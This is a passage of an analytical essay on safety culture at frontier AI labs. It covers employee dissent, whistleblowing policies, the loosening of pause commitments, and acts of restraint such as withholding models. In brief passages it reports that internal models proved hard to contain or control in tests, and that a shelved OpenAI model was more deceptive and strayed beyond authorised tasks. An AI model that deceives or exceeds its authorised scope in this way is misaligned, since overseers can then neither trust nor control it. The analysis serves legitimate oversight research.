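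Distrust of this kind would raise enmity in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's racing model. With a lead of 0.2, the highest safety level at which the leader can still win falls from 0.4 to 0.25 when enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Two labs full of well-meaning people could therefore run a more dangerous race than two indifferent labs if each is convinced that the other would cause a catastrophe.

Zarkesh's argument has weaknesses, however. Anthropic might be right about its rivals. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave it the highest grade, although that grade was only a C+, which is weak support for racing. Zarkesh himself credits Anthropic with delaying its next big training run and moving many researchers from improving models to safety, so it is sometimes willing to risk its lead. People who leave a company also have their own motives for finding fault with it. He says his doubts hardened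 during three months of conversations with people elsewhere, so his new circle may have influenced him as his old one did.

Other insiders worry about nearly the opposite problem. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), three former employees and two people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Most of its early employees came from groups concerned about AI risk, but it now employs more than 5,000 people. It has also lost support outside the company. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously.

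Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision and has tried to show that it is possible "to build AI carefully and succeed commercially". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

Anthropic's culture could be both too uniform and too diluted. New hires may quickly pick up the company's low opinion of OpenAI, because people repeat it in ordinary conversation and it flatters everyone present. They would take longer to learn the habit of delaying their own project over an odd test result.

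### When serving staff criticise their own company

Coxon's resignation was unusual because people who stayed publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic is trying its best but does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior the employee, the more concerned they were.

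Edmondson's hospital study suggests that these posts are a sign that people at Anthropic feel able to say what they think. The posts could also be a sign of weak cohesion, since staff normally keep such criticism inside the company. The study also implies that a lab with no public critics isn't necessarily healthier, because its staff may be too frightened to complain rather than have nothing to complain about.

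The favourable reading is probably right about Hubinger, but his case is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so an employee who says that AI could kill everyone is not contradicting the company. Saying that Anthropic has no plan is more awkward for it, though Hubinger softened the remark with praise for the effort. A more demanding test would be whether an employee could say publicly that Anthropic should not have released a particular model, or that OpenAI could be trusted to lead, and still keep their influence. Influence matters because Hirschman's official doubters were also free to object, but their objections did not stop the war.

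Anthropic's leaders have been more guarded. Nate Soares, a prominent opponent of building superintelligence, describes a September television interview with Amodei in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), published under the pen name So8res. He writes that when Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that description almost immediately, and his original post supports him, since it criticised both companies by name.

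Comparing what OpenAI staff said before and after the October dismissals would be useful. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 employees had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which seems unlikely if everyone at the company was afraid. If far fewer were willing to sign a similar petition in 2027, that would suggest that the dismissals had silenced people, although some may have changed their minds.

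On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at both companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Axios said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these internal models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

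"Many employees" could mean thirty people or three thousand, so the report is weak evidence of how widespread the doubts are. Still, it suggests that these workforces are less united than their admirers or critics assume. People who agree that a model is dangerous can still disagree about whether to fix it, contain it or stop training. Leaders can exploit such a split by choosing the least burdensome remedy. But the split should also make dissent easier, since an employee with doubts is more likely to find a colleague who shares them.

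### Whistleblowing policies and the law

An employee who doesn't want to resign or post on X needs another way to report a danger. The Future of Life Institute scored the labs' whistleblowing policies in its July 2026 Index, using 29 items drawn mostly from international standards such as the European Union's whistleblowing directive. Each item gets 0 to 10 points, and the overall score is the average of the scores for five groups of items.

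| Group of items | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ways to report, and who can use them | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| How the company investigates | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Records, training and outside checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Concerns specific to AI safety | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

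The differences among the top three are too small to mean much. The scores also depend on what companies disclosed, because missing information counts as zero. Google DeepMind has no public policy of its own, and much of its score comes from answers it gave in the Institute's survey. xAI's score comes from a survey it answered for the previous edition.

On individual items, OpenAI scored zero for protecting employees who report AI risks to outside safety bodies and regulators, while Anthropic and Google got full marks. Months later, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, who had been its contact with METR. He was doing an assigned job rather than blowing the whistle, so a better policy might not have saved him, but he would at least have known what protection he had. Anthropic scored zero for protecting employees who go to the press after other channels have failed, which was the last request in the 2024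 letter. OpenAI got half marks for this and Google got full marks.

Meta's policy and practice differ widely. Its rules against retaliation scored well, but it obtained an emergency ruling that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir criticising the company. She faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach of her non-disparagement agreement.

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has barred frontier developers from punishing covered employees who tell the authorities, or a responsible person inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law itself. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show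 by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Illinois has passed a similar law.

The law's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which probably excludes most people who train models, such as Coxon. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. An employee who sees a company quietly shorten its tests might not be able to show that the danger was specific or large enough to qualify, but she could still report a breach of the safety framework that the law requires the company to follow. The law also does not protect reports to journalists or to private evaluators like METR.

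A good score or a legal duty doesn't show that anyone uses these channels. None of the five labs earned any points for tracking how many reports it receives, how fast it deals with them or whether the people who made them suffered for it, or for checking on those people for a year afterwards. The Institute also suggests an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, but it cites no such survey for any of the five. A lab could run one in a week, and even a disappointing result would be useful, because leaders can't tell from an unused hotline whether staff are afraid to raise concerns.

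## Whether organisation or competition explains weakened promises

If a company rewrites its safety framework before doing something the old version prohibited, its employees have no violation to report. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all loosened their pause commitments, though Anthropic and OpenAI have also held back models they could have sold. If internal upheaval causes labs to weaken their promises, the stable labs should have kept theirs. If competition is the cause, labs with very different organisations should have loosened their promises in similar ways, and they should rarely have held back models unless doing so cost them little revenue.

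### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. It committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models reached a level before the required safeguards were in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement on the British government's proposals, describes the commitment to pause or delay as perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

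In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic made almost no allowance for less careful rivals. If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and even then Anthropic would have consulted governments first. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay about the company's plans to sell shares, wrongly dates a general exit clause about competitors to this version. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, traces that clause to the second version, of October 2024.

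| Version | If the safeguards are not ready | If a rival is less careful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | No change, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Use equally strong interim measures; failing that, withdraw the model or delete it, and pause training of any model as capable | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if it publicly acknowledges the risk and presses the US government to regulate |
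| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Anthropic promises delays only if it has a clear lead or if its competitors have strong safeguards |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It moved more demanding measures, such as protecting its models from theft by foreign governments, to the industry list, and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In return, it promised a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally.

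Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for weakening its promises. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. But it conceded in the policy itself that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

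Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in its announcement: test results were often too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and a single company might be unable to meet the highest security standard, which the research organisation RAND describes as "currently not possible". These difficulties are real, but they don't all support the same change. Ambiguous tests are a reason to design better ones, or to pause on weaker evidence. Dropping the pause is justified only if a company pausing alone would do more harm than good, which depends on what its rivals would do.

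The timing also suited Anthropic. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels. Sympathetic readers will think the company fixed a bad rule before it had to break it, while hostile readers will think it relaxed the rule as its models approached the threshold.

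Many outsiders took the hostile view. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by Mowshowitz, describes close observers who believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and some of them now think labs' safety promises are worthless. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called such changes a "moving goalpost". Part of the anger comes from how people at Anthropic had described the policy. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, one longtime critic said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses was tied so that he could not steer towards the sirens.

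### The clauses about rivals at the other labs

OpenAI loosened its safety commitments ten months before Anthropic dropped its pledge. Under its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated the risk remaining after safeguards as "medium" or lower, and could develop the model further only if that risk was "high" or lower. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added an exception under which the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards".

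Before using the exception, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to stay stronger than the rival's. OpenAI presented the exception as a response to shifts among the leading developers. After the update, Fortune (2025) quoted critics including Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. The Decoder noted that the update came soon after reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews.

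These conditions are stricter than they look in isolation, but they would work badly if every lab had them. If a careless company released a dangerous model, OpenAI could lower its safeguards to slightly above that company's, and a third lab could then lower its own to slightly above OpenAI's. Each could truthfully say that it had added little to an existing risk. Anthropic used the same reasoning in its 2024 exception, when it wrote that the increase in risk attributable to it "would be small".

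OpenAI's framework still includes a commitment that has no close equivalent in Anthropic's current one. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has worked out what safeguards would be good enough. This requirement doesn't depend on what rivals do, although the exception could presumably override it.

Google DeepMind added a similar condition in February 2025. In its first framework, of May 2024, it had said that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, it would put development or release on hold, or take other steps to keep the model below the dangerous level. In the 2025 version, it warned that its adoption of its own measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It argued that some safeguards do society little good unless every developer has them. This applies to protecting a model from theft, for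 example, if thieves can steal an equally capable one elsewhere, but it applies less to checking whether a company's own model obeys its operators.

Meta made the bluntest promise, that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduced the passage in December 2025. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted Meta among the four labs that had weakened or voided their pledges, some of them citing conditions tied to competitors. The Institute's summary does not date or explain Meta's change, and in its main recommendations the Institute asks only Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore what they had promised. Meta's case is therefore the least useful for judging whether organisation or competition explains the weakened promises.

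### Models that Anthropic and OpenAI held back

In April 2026, two months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in virtually every major operating system and browser, and it could write working attacks on them without human help, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. By June, about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries had access.

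Anthropic's framework did not clearly require this, the company's most visible act of restraint. Version 2.2 had listed hacking as an ability to keep assessing but set no threshold for it, and Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0, released shortly before the decision, removed it from the list. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployment decisions, but there is little public information about who argued for this one.

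The restriction delayed ordinary sales by about two months, until Anthropic released a model of the same class with stronger safeguards in June. But *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that exclusive access became a selling point, and that Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in late May. Some people suspected that the claims of danger were partly marketing. Epoch AI, a research institute, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but less clear progress in finding them.

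OpenAI's two-week pause in training that August was a more direct case of a company following its rules. OpenAI stopped before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, which roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. At the time, according to TNW, the company was preparing to sell shares and had annualised revenue above $40 billion. It has not said who made the decision. There is no public sign that it considered using its exception for rivals, which would have been hard to justify because Anthropic had released its comparable models with safeguards.

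In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters quoted the company's head of safety, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. Jain explained the decision publicly, but it is unclear whether she had the power to make it. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision probably delayed its product line by a matter of weeks.

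### What happened in the six months before

The table below lists five weakened promises and four acts of caution. In one act of caution, in May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new model when it could neither prove nor rule out that the model needed them. That month, it also narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees capable of it did not significantly affect the risk.

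| Date and company | What it did | Reorganisation or leader's exit | Funding | Rival's launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024, Anthropic | Weakened: broader exception for rivals, less frequent tests | None known | None completed | OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview |
| February 2025, Google DeepMind | Weakened: made its measures depend on others | Google moved product teams into DeepMind | None needed; Alphabet pays | DeepSeek's R1 |
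| April 2025, OpenAI | Weakened: exception for rivals | Closed AGI Readiness | $40 billion round | DeepSeek's R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| May 2025, Anthropic | Weakened: narrower security standard | None known | $3.5 billion round | Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 |
| May 2025, Anthropic | Restraint: stricter safeguards as a precaution | None known | $3.5 billion round | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 |
| February 2026, Anthropic | Weakened: dropped its pause commitment | New technology chief; a safeguards researcher resigned | $30 billion round | Google's Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 |
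| April 2026, Anthropic | Restraint: restricted Mythos Preview | Two safety leaders left | $30 billion round | Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 |
| August 2026, OpenAI | Restraint: paused training | Merged safety into research; head of safety systems left | Filed to go public | Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Fable 5 |
| September 2026, OpenAI | Restraint: shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The same merger, and more exits | Filed to go public | Fable 5 |

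A rival launched a model in the six months before each of the nine decisions, but this is weak evidence that competition caused them, because rivals launch models so often. If four competitors each release two major models a year at random times, an average six-month period contains four launches, and the chance of a period with none is about 2%. Large funding rounds are nearly as common. Anthropic announced them in March and September 2025 and in February and May 2026, never much more than six months apart, so almost any day in that period had a round in the six months before it.

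In the table, funding or a step towards a share sale preceded three of the five weakenings and all four acts of restraint. Reorganisations or exits preceded three of the five weakenings and three of the four acts of restraint. Taken as evidence of cause, these counts would suggest that raising money makes labs more careful, which is implausible. The clearest example of the problem is from May 2025, when one company made two decisions after the same events, one a weakening and the other an act of restraint.

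Six months may also be the wrong period. A complete rewrite like version 3.0 probably takes many months to draft, so Anthropic may have decided on it before the February funding round or the exits that winter. Some of those exits could have been reactions to the coming change. A better test would compare each lab's behaviour when it was ahead with its behaviour when it was behind, or examine dated drafts to see which events the writers were responding to. Outsiders can roughly tell which lab is ahead, but they don't have access to the drafts.

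### How the four views fare

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI is more informative than the dates, and shows that a stable organisation was neither sufficient to preserve a promise nor necessary to hold back a model. Anthropic had kept all seven founders and had a trust to guard its mission, yet it removed its promise to pause. OpenAI had closed three safety teams and lost several safety leaders, yet it kept its instruction to halt at the Critical level and followed it within weeks of another reorganisation. By then, both companies had written exceptions based on rivals' actions.

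Competition explains the changes in wording better than any of the other views. Anthropic has a trust, OpenAI sits under a foundation and Google DeepMind is a division of a listed corporation, yet all three made their safeguards depend on other developers within about six months of each other. Pressure from investors can't explain the pattern alone, because Google DeepMind does not raise money from them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing down, but the Future of Life Institute found that they did so only on condition that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time.

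Copying between labs could also explain some of the similarity. Many labs modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had adopted reports like Anthropic's in its 2025 update. Once one company had written an exception for rivals, others could copy it without facing any new competitive pressure. A company that had lost interest in an expensive promise would also have good reason to blame its rivals, since competition is a respectable excuse, and outsiders could not easily tell whether it was the real cause.

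The competition view, at least in its simple form, has more trouble explaining the acts of restraint. OpenAI stopped training two months after Anthropic launched Fable 5. Anthropic gave up a $200 million Pentagon contract in early 2026, around the time it dropped its pledge, because it would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But in the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team with a bigger lead can take more precautions and still win. Mythos Preview was well ahead of its rivals at hacking. GPT-6 Astra held the top score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities until November, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, so OpenAI was probably in the lead when it paused and when it shelved the next model. Anthropic applied the same logic in version 3.0, where one of its two promises to delay a highly capable model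 lasts only while Anthropic has a significant lead. The other applies when its competitors have strong safeguards.

On this reading, competition limits how cautious a lab can be, and something else determines whether it is that cautious. Mythos Preview is a good candidate for a case that culture explains, because no written rule required the restriction and the decision had to come from the company's habits and priorities. GPT-6.1 Astra is similar, since OpenAI seems to have applied its internal alignment standards rather than one of the capability thresholds in its framework. Both cases are evidence against the claim that labs in a hurry always choose to launch. They are weaker evidence about decisions nobody notices, such as how long to spend on a test.

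The record gives little support to the view that independent authority is the deciding factor, though the view has hardly been tested. Managers seem to have chosen restraint themselves in all three of the 2026 cases, and no outside body is known to have ordered it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the framework, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, so the pledge was removed through the proper procedure. But directors chosen by the trust did not become a majority of the board until April 2026, two months after the pledge was removed. Support for the view would require a case in which managers wanted to launch and an independent body refused, and no such case is public.

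OpenAI's merger of its safety and research staff did not prevent either of the company's acts of restraint, which is mildly encouraging for the merger's defenders. But they had argued that safety staff would correct problems during training, and OpenAI caught this problem late, when the model it shelved was nearly finished. Two months was too short for the merger to have changed much about how OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Astra, so the next few models will be a fairer test.

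### Restraint that nobody sees

These acts of restraint all became public, and there must be others that did not. A lab might cancel a training run because of a worrying result and never mention it, to avoid helping competitors or alarming customers. A lab might also cut a test short without changing its framework. The table omits both kinds of event, and there is no good way to estimate which is more common.

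Companies also have more reason to show some kinds of restraint than others. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that customers reward refusals they can see, like the one that lost Anthropic its Pentagon contract, but can't reward a decision not to train a model because they never hear about it. SaferAI, which grades labs' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, with no visible effect on what investors would pay. If the essay is right, any public list of examples of restraint will over-represent restraint at launch and under-represent early restraint, which could matter more for the most dangerous models.

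The table also over-represents leading labs, because a company whose models are a year behind has nothing comparable to withhold, however careful it is. A list of cases where labs showed restraint should also leave out models that were stopped for other reasons. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release. Users lost access just as they would have in a voluntary withdrawal, but the suspension is not evidence of restraint by Anthropic.

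### Whether a weaker promise can be more honest

Williams and Freund were at first unhappy that Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment, but later came to see the new policy more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment but use the exception for rivals, which would tempt it to play down how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and offer something in exchange. They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. Others doubted it too, and the probability on a prediction market that the policy would ever lead to a pause fell from roughly one in three to about 2%.

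A promise can also distort the evidence it depends on. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. Removing those consequences should make it easier for staff to describe a danger frankly. This is a good argument for any lab that judges its own models, but it supports having someone else judge them at least as strongly as it supports removing the consequences.

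The case for honesty also undervalues the alarm caused when a company publicly breaks a promise. Using its old exception would have made headlines, because Anthropic would have had to acknowledge that AI systems, including its own, posed a serious risk to the world, and then campaign for regulation. Williams and Freund concede that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending a launch will not cause the same alarm. They also worry that other labs will copy the weaker promise without the new reports.

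Anthropic's later actions favour the revision somewhat, but they don't settle the matter. The company clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, and it restricted Mythos Preview the same month although no pledge required it to. But promises are most useful when a company would rather not keep them, and nobody has yet seen Anthropic in that position under the new policy. If that happens, the public will depend on the company's own risk report to find out. Since version 3.2 of the policy, from late April 2026, the trust can ask for an outside review of that report and must approve the reviewers.

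## How much outsiders can tell about a lab's culture

Besides a company's own risk report, outsiders can learn about what happens inside a lab from scorecards, counts of safety staff, public resignations and, since 2026, reports from evaluators who work inside the companies. These sources measure things that are easier to see from outside than safety culture itself, and they mislead in different ways.

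### Scorecards

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's Index graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Each of its seven experts graded only the subjects they knew about and could weight the indicators within a subject as they liked. The Institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means the experts all chose C or were split between B and D.

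| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
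| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Culture is a small part of the overall score. Only one of the four indicators in the governance subject is mainly about whether employees feel safe raising concerns. It would make up about 4% of the score if the experts weighted everything equally. The Institute concedes that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture, and that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

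Companies that disclose more will tend to score better. Five of the nine returned the Institute's 35-question survey, and one subject grades information sharing. Leaving that subject out barely affects the ranking. Averaging the letter grades for the other five changes the order of only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which were 0.01 apart. Disclosure probably matters more through the other subjects, because the experts can't give credit for a test or a hotline they don't know about.

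The experts also disagreed about how to judge DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, where nobody had reported cases of retaliation. Some thought this left little to evaluate, while others thought the clean record was at least worth noting. A clean record means less at a company that few investigative reporters cover.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) looks only at companies' published safety frameworks. It scores twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives a quotation and reasoning for every score so readers can check it. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%.

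Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on risk culture, which mostly means that they wrote little about culture in their frameworks. A lab whose engineers routinely delay launches over odd test results would get no credit for this if its framework did not mention it, and a careless lab could gain points by adding a paragraph about open discussion. Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do.

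The findings about authority are more informative, because a power to stop a launch is of little use unless it is written down. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero for internal audit. It was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored companies on eight promises that the Biden administration had secured from 2023 onwards, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point only if the company itself had published enough to show that it had kept its promise. The 16 signatories, which did not include xAI, scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google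 with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Meta scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%.

OpenAI's first place shows that a score like this can be a poor measure of culture. The evidence ran to the end of 2024, the year OpenAI closed two safety teams and rushed the testing of GPT-4o. Press reports of this could not lower its score because Wang and colleagues used only what companies published about themselves. They also gave credit for good steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. OpenAI missed five points, including one for giving its trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI company, earned that point.

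Scoring the yes-or-no questions also required judgement. Two of the researchers scored everything separately and agreed 76% of the time before discussing their differences. If they had awarded points at random at the average rate, they would have agreed about half the time.

All three scorecards rank Anthropic first or second. That is some evidence in its favour, but much weaker than three independent findings would be, because the scorers relied on many of the same company documents.

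### Counting safety staff

Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* summarises a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, in which Olson (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, while xAI reportedly had two or three. Olson called her figures a rough estimate.

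Other estimates are very different. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put OpenAI's safety staff at 15 and Google DeepMind's at 30. A few months of hiring surely can't explain the gap between 15 and 200 at OpenAI. The post counted only technical safety researchers, while the figure of 200 probably includes people who test models before launch or stop customers misusing them, so both counts could be roughly right.

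Merging teams makes safety work even harder for outsiders to measure. Suppose a lab with 50 safety staff and 500 other researchers puts them all in one department and tells them that safety is part of everyone's job. The lab now has no safety staff if outsiders count by job title and 550 if they count by job description. They can't tell from either count whether anyone's work has changed. For that, they would need to know how people spend their time, which companies don't publish and may not record.

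The percentage also depends on how many other people a company employs. Mentat notes that three days after the column appeared, OpenAI was reported to be planning to nearly double its workforce. If OpenAI doubled its staff and kept the same 200 safety employees, their share would halve even if their work didn't change.

The number of safety staff is most useful to outsiders when it is very low. Two or three people almost certainly can't test a frontier model properly for biological, chemical and hacking risks, however one defines safety work. At labs with more safety staff, what those staff can stop and how much computing power they get matter more than how many there are. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people and still couldn't get the computing power it asked for.

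Publications are another possible measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers into safety, capabilities and other work. OpenAI's posts covered 2016 to 2025, or only about six a year, so reclassifying one would change a typical year's safety share by about 17 percentage points. A lab can also publish its safety research while keeping secret whatever makes its models better, so the safety share of its publications could rise while the safety share of its work fell.

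### What three public resignations should tell a reader

Resignations get far more attention than scorecards. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026, several of them with public farewells. Newton's *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic had 159 million views. But departures are routine at large companies, and one with 5,000 employees and annual turnover of 15% loses about 14 people a week.

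The following example uses invented numbers to show how much a few public resignations should change a reader's mind. Imagine a safety team of 100 people from which 15 would leave in an ordinary year. Chance alone would make that number vary, and anything from about 8 to 22 would be unremarkable. Now compare two possible labs:

- At the healthy lab, 15 people leave in a year, 2 of them because they are worried about safety.
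- At the troubled lab, 20 people leave, 8 of them because they are worried about safety.

The total number of exits hardly helps to tell these labs apart, because 20 is within the ordinary range. Public resignations help more. Suppose that half of the worried leavers go public and nobody else does. The healthy lab would have one public resignation a year on average, and the troubled lab would have four. If people decide independently, exactly three would occur in about 6% of years at the healthy lab and 20% of years at the troubled one. A reader who initially thought the two equally likely, and then saw three public resignations in a year, should put the chance that the lab is troubled at about 76%.

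Three angry public letters are real evidence about a lab's culture, but weaker than they might seem. Contented people leave quietly, so every public letter is critical at both the healthy lab and the unhealthy one. At the healthy lab, 13 of the 15 people who left had no complaint about safety. Reporters also watch several labs at once. If five labs were all healthy, there would still be about a one in three chance each year that at least one had three or more public resignations, and that lab would be in the news.

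The result depends heavily on how willing worried people are to speak publicly. If *q* is the chance that a worried leaver goes public, three public resignations are 64 × e^(−6*q*) times as likely at the troubled lab as at the healthy one. The troubled lab has 8 worried leavers and the healthy lab has 2. The 64 is the ratio of these numbers, 4, cubed for the three resignations, and the 6 is the difference between them.

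| Chance that a worried leaver goes public | Expected at the healthy lab | Expected at the troubled lab | Chance the lab is troubled, after three | Chance the lab is troubled, after none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10%, because exit terms deter most people | 0.2 | 0.8 | 97% | 35% |
| 50% | 1 | 4 | 76% | 5% |
| 100% | 2 | 8 | 14% | Under 1% |

Three public resignations are very strong evidence of trouble if exit terms silence most people, while a year with none is only slightly reassuring. If everyone speaks freely, three resignations are evidence against trouble, because a troubled lab would have produced about eight. In this example, three resignations stop being evidence of trouble and become evidence against it once *q*, the share of people who speak freely, passes about 70%.

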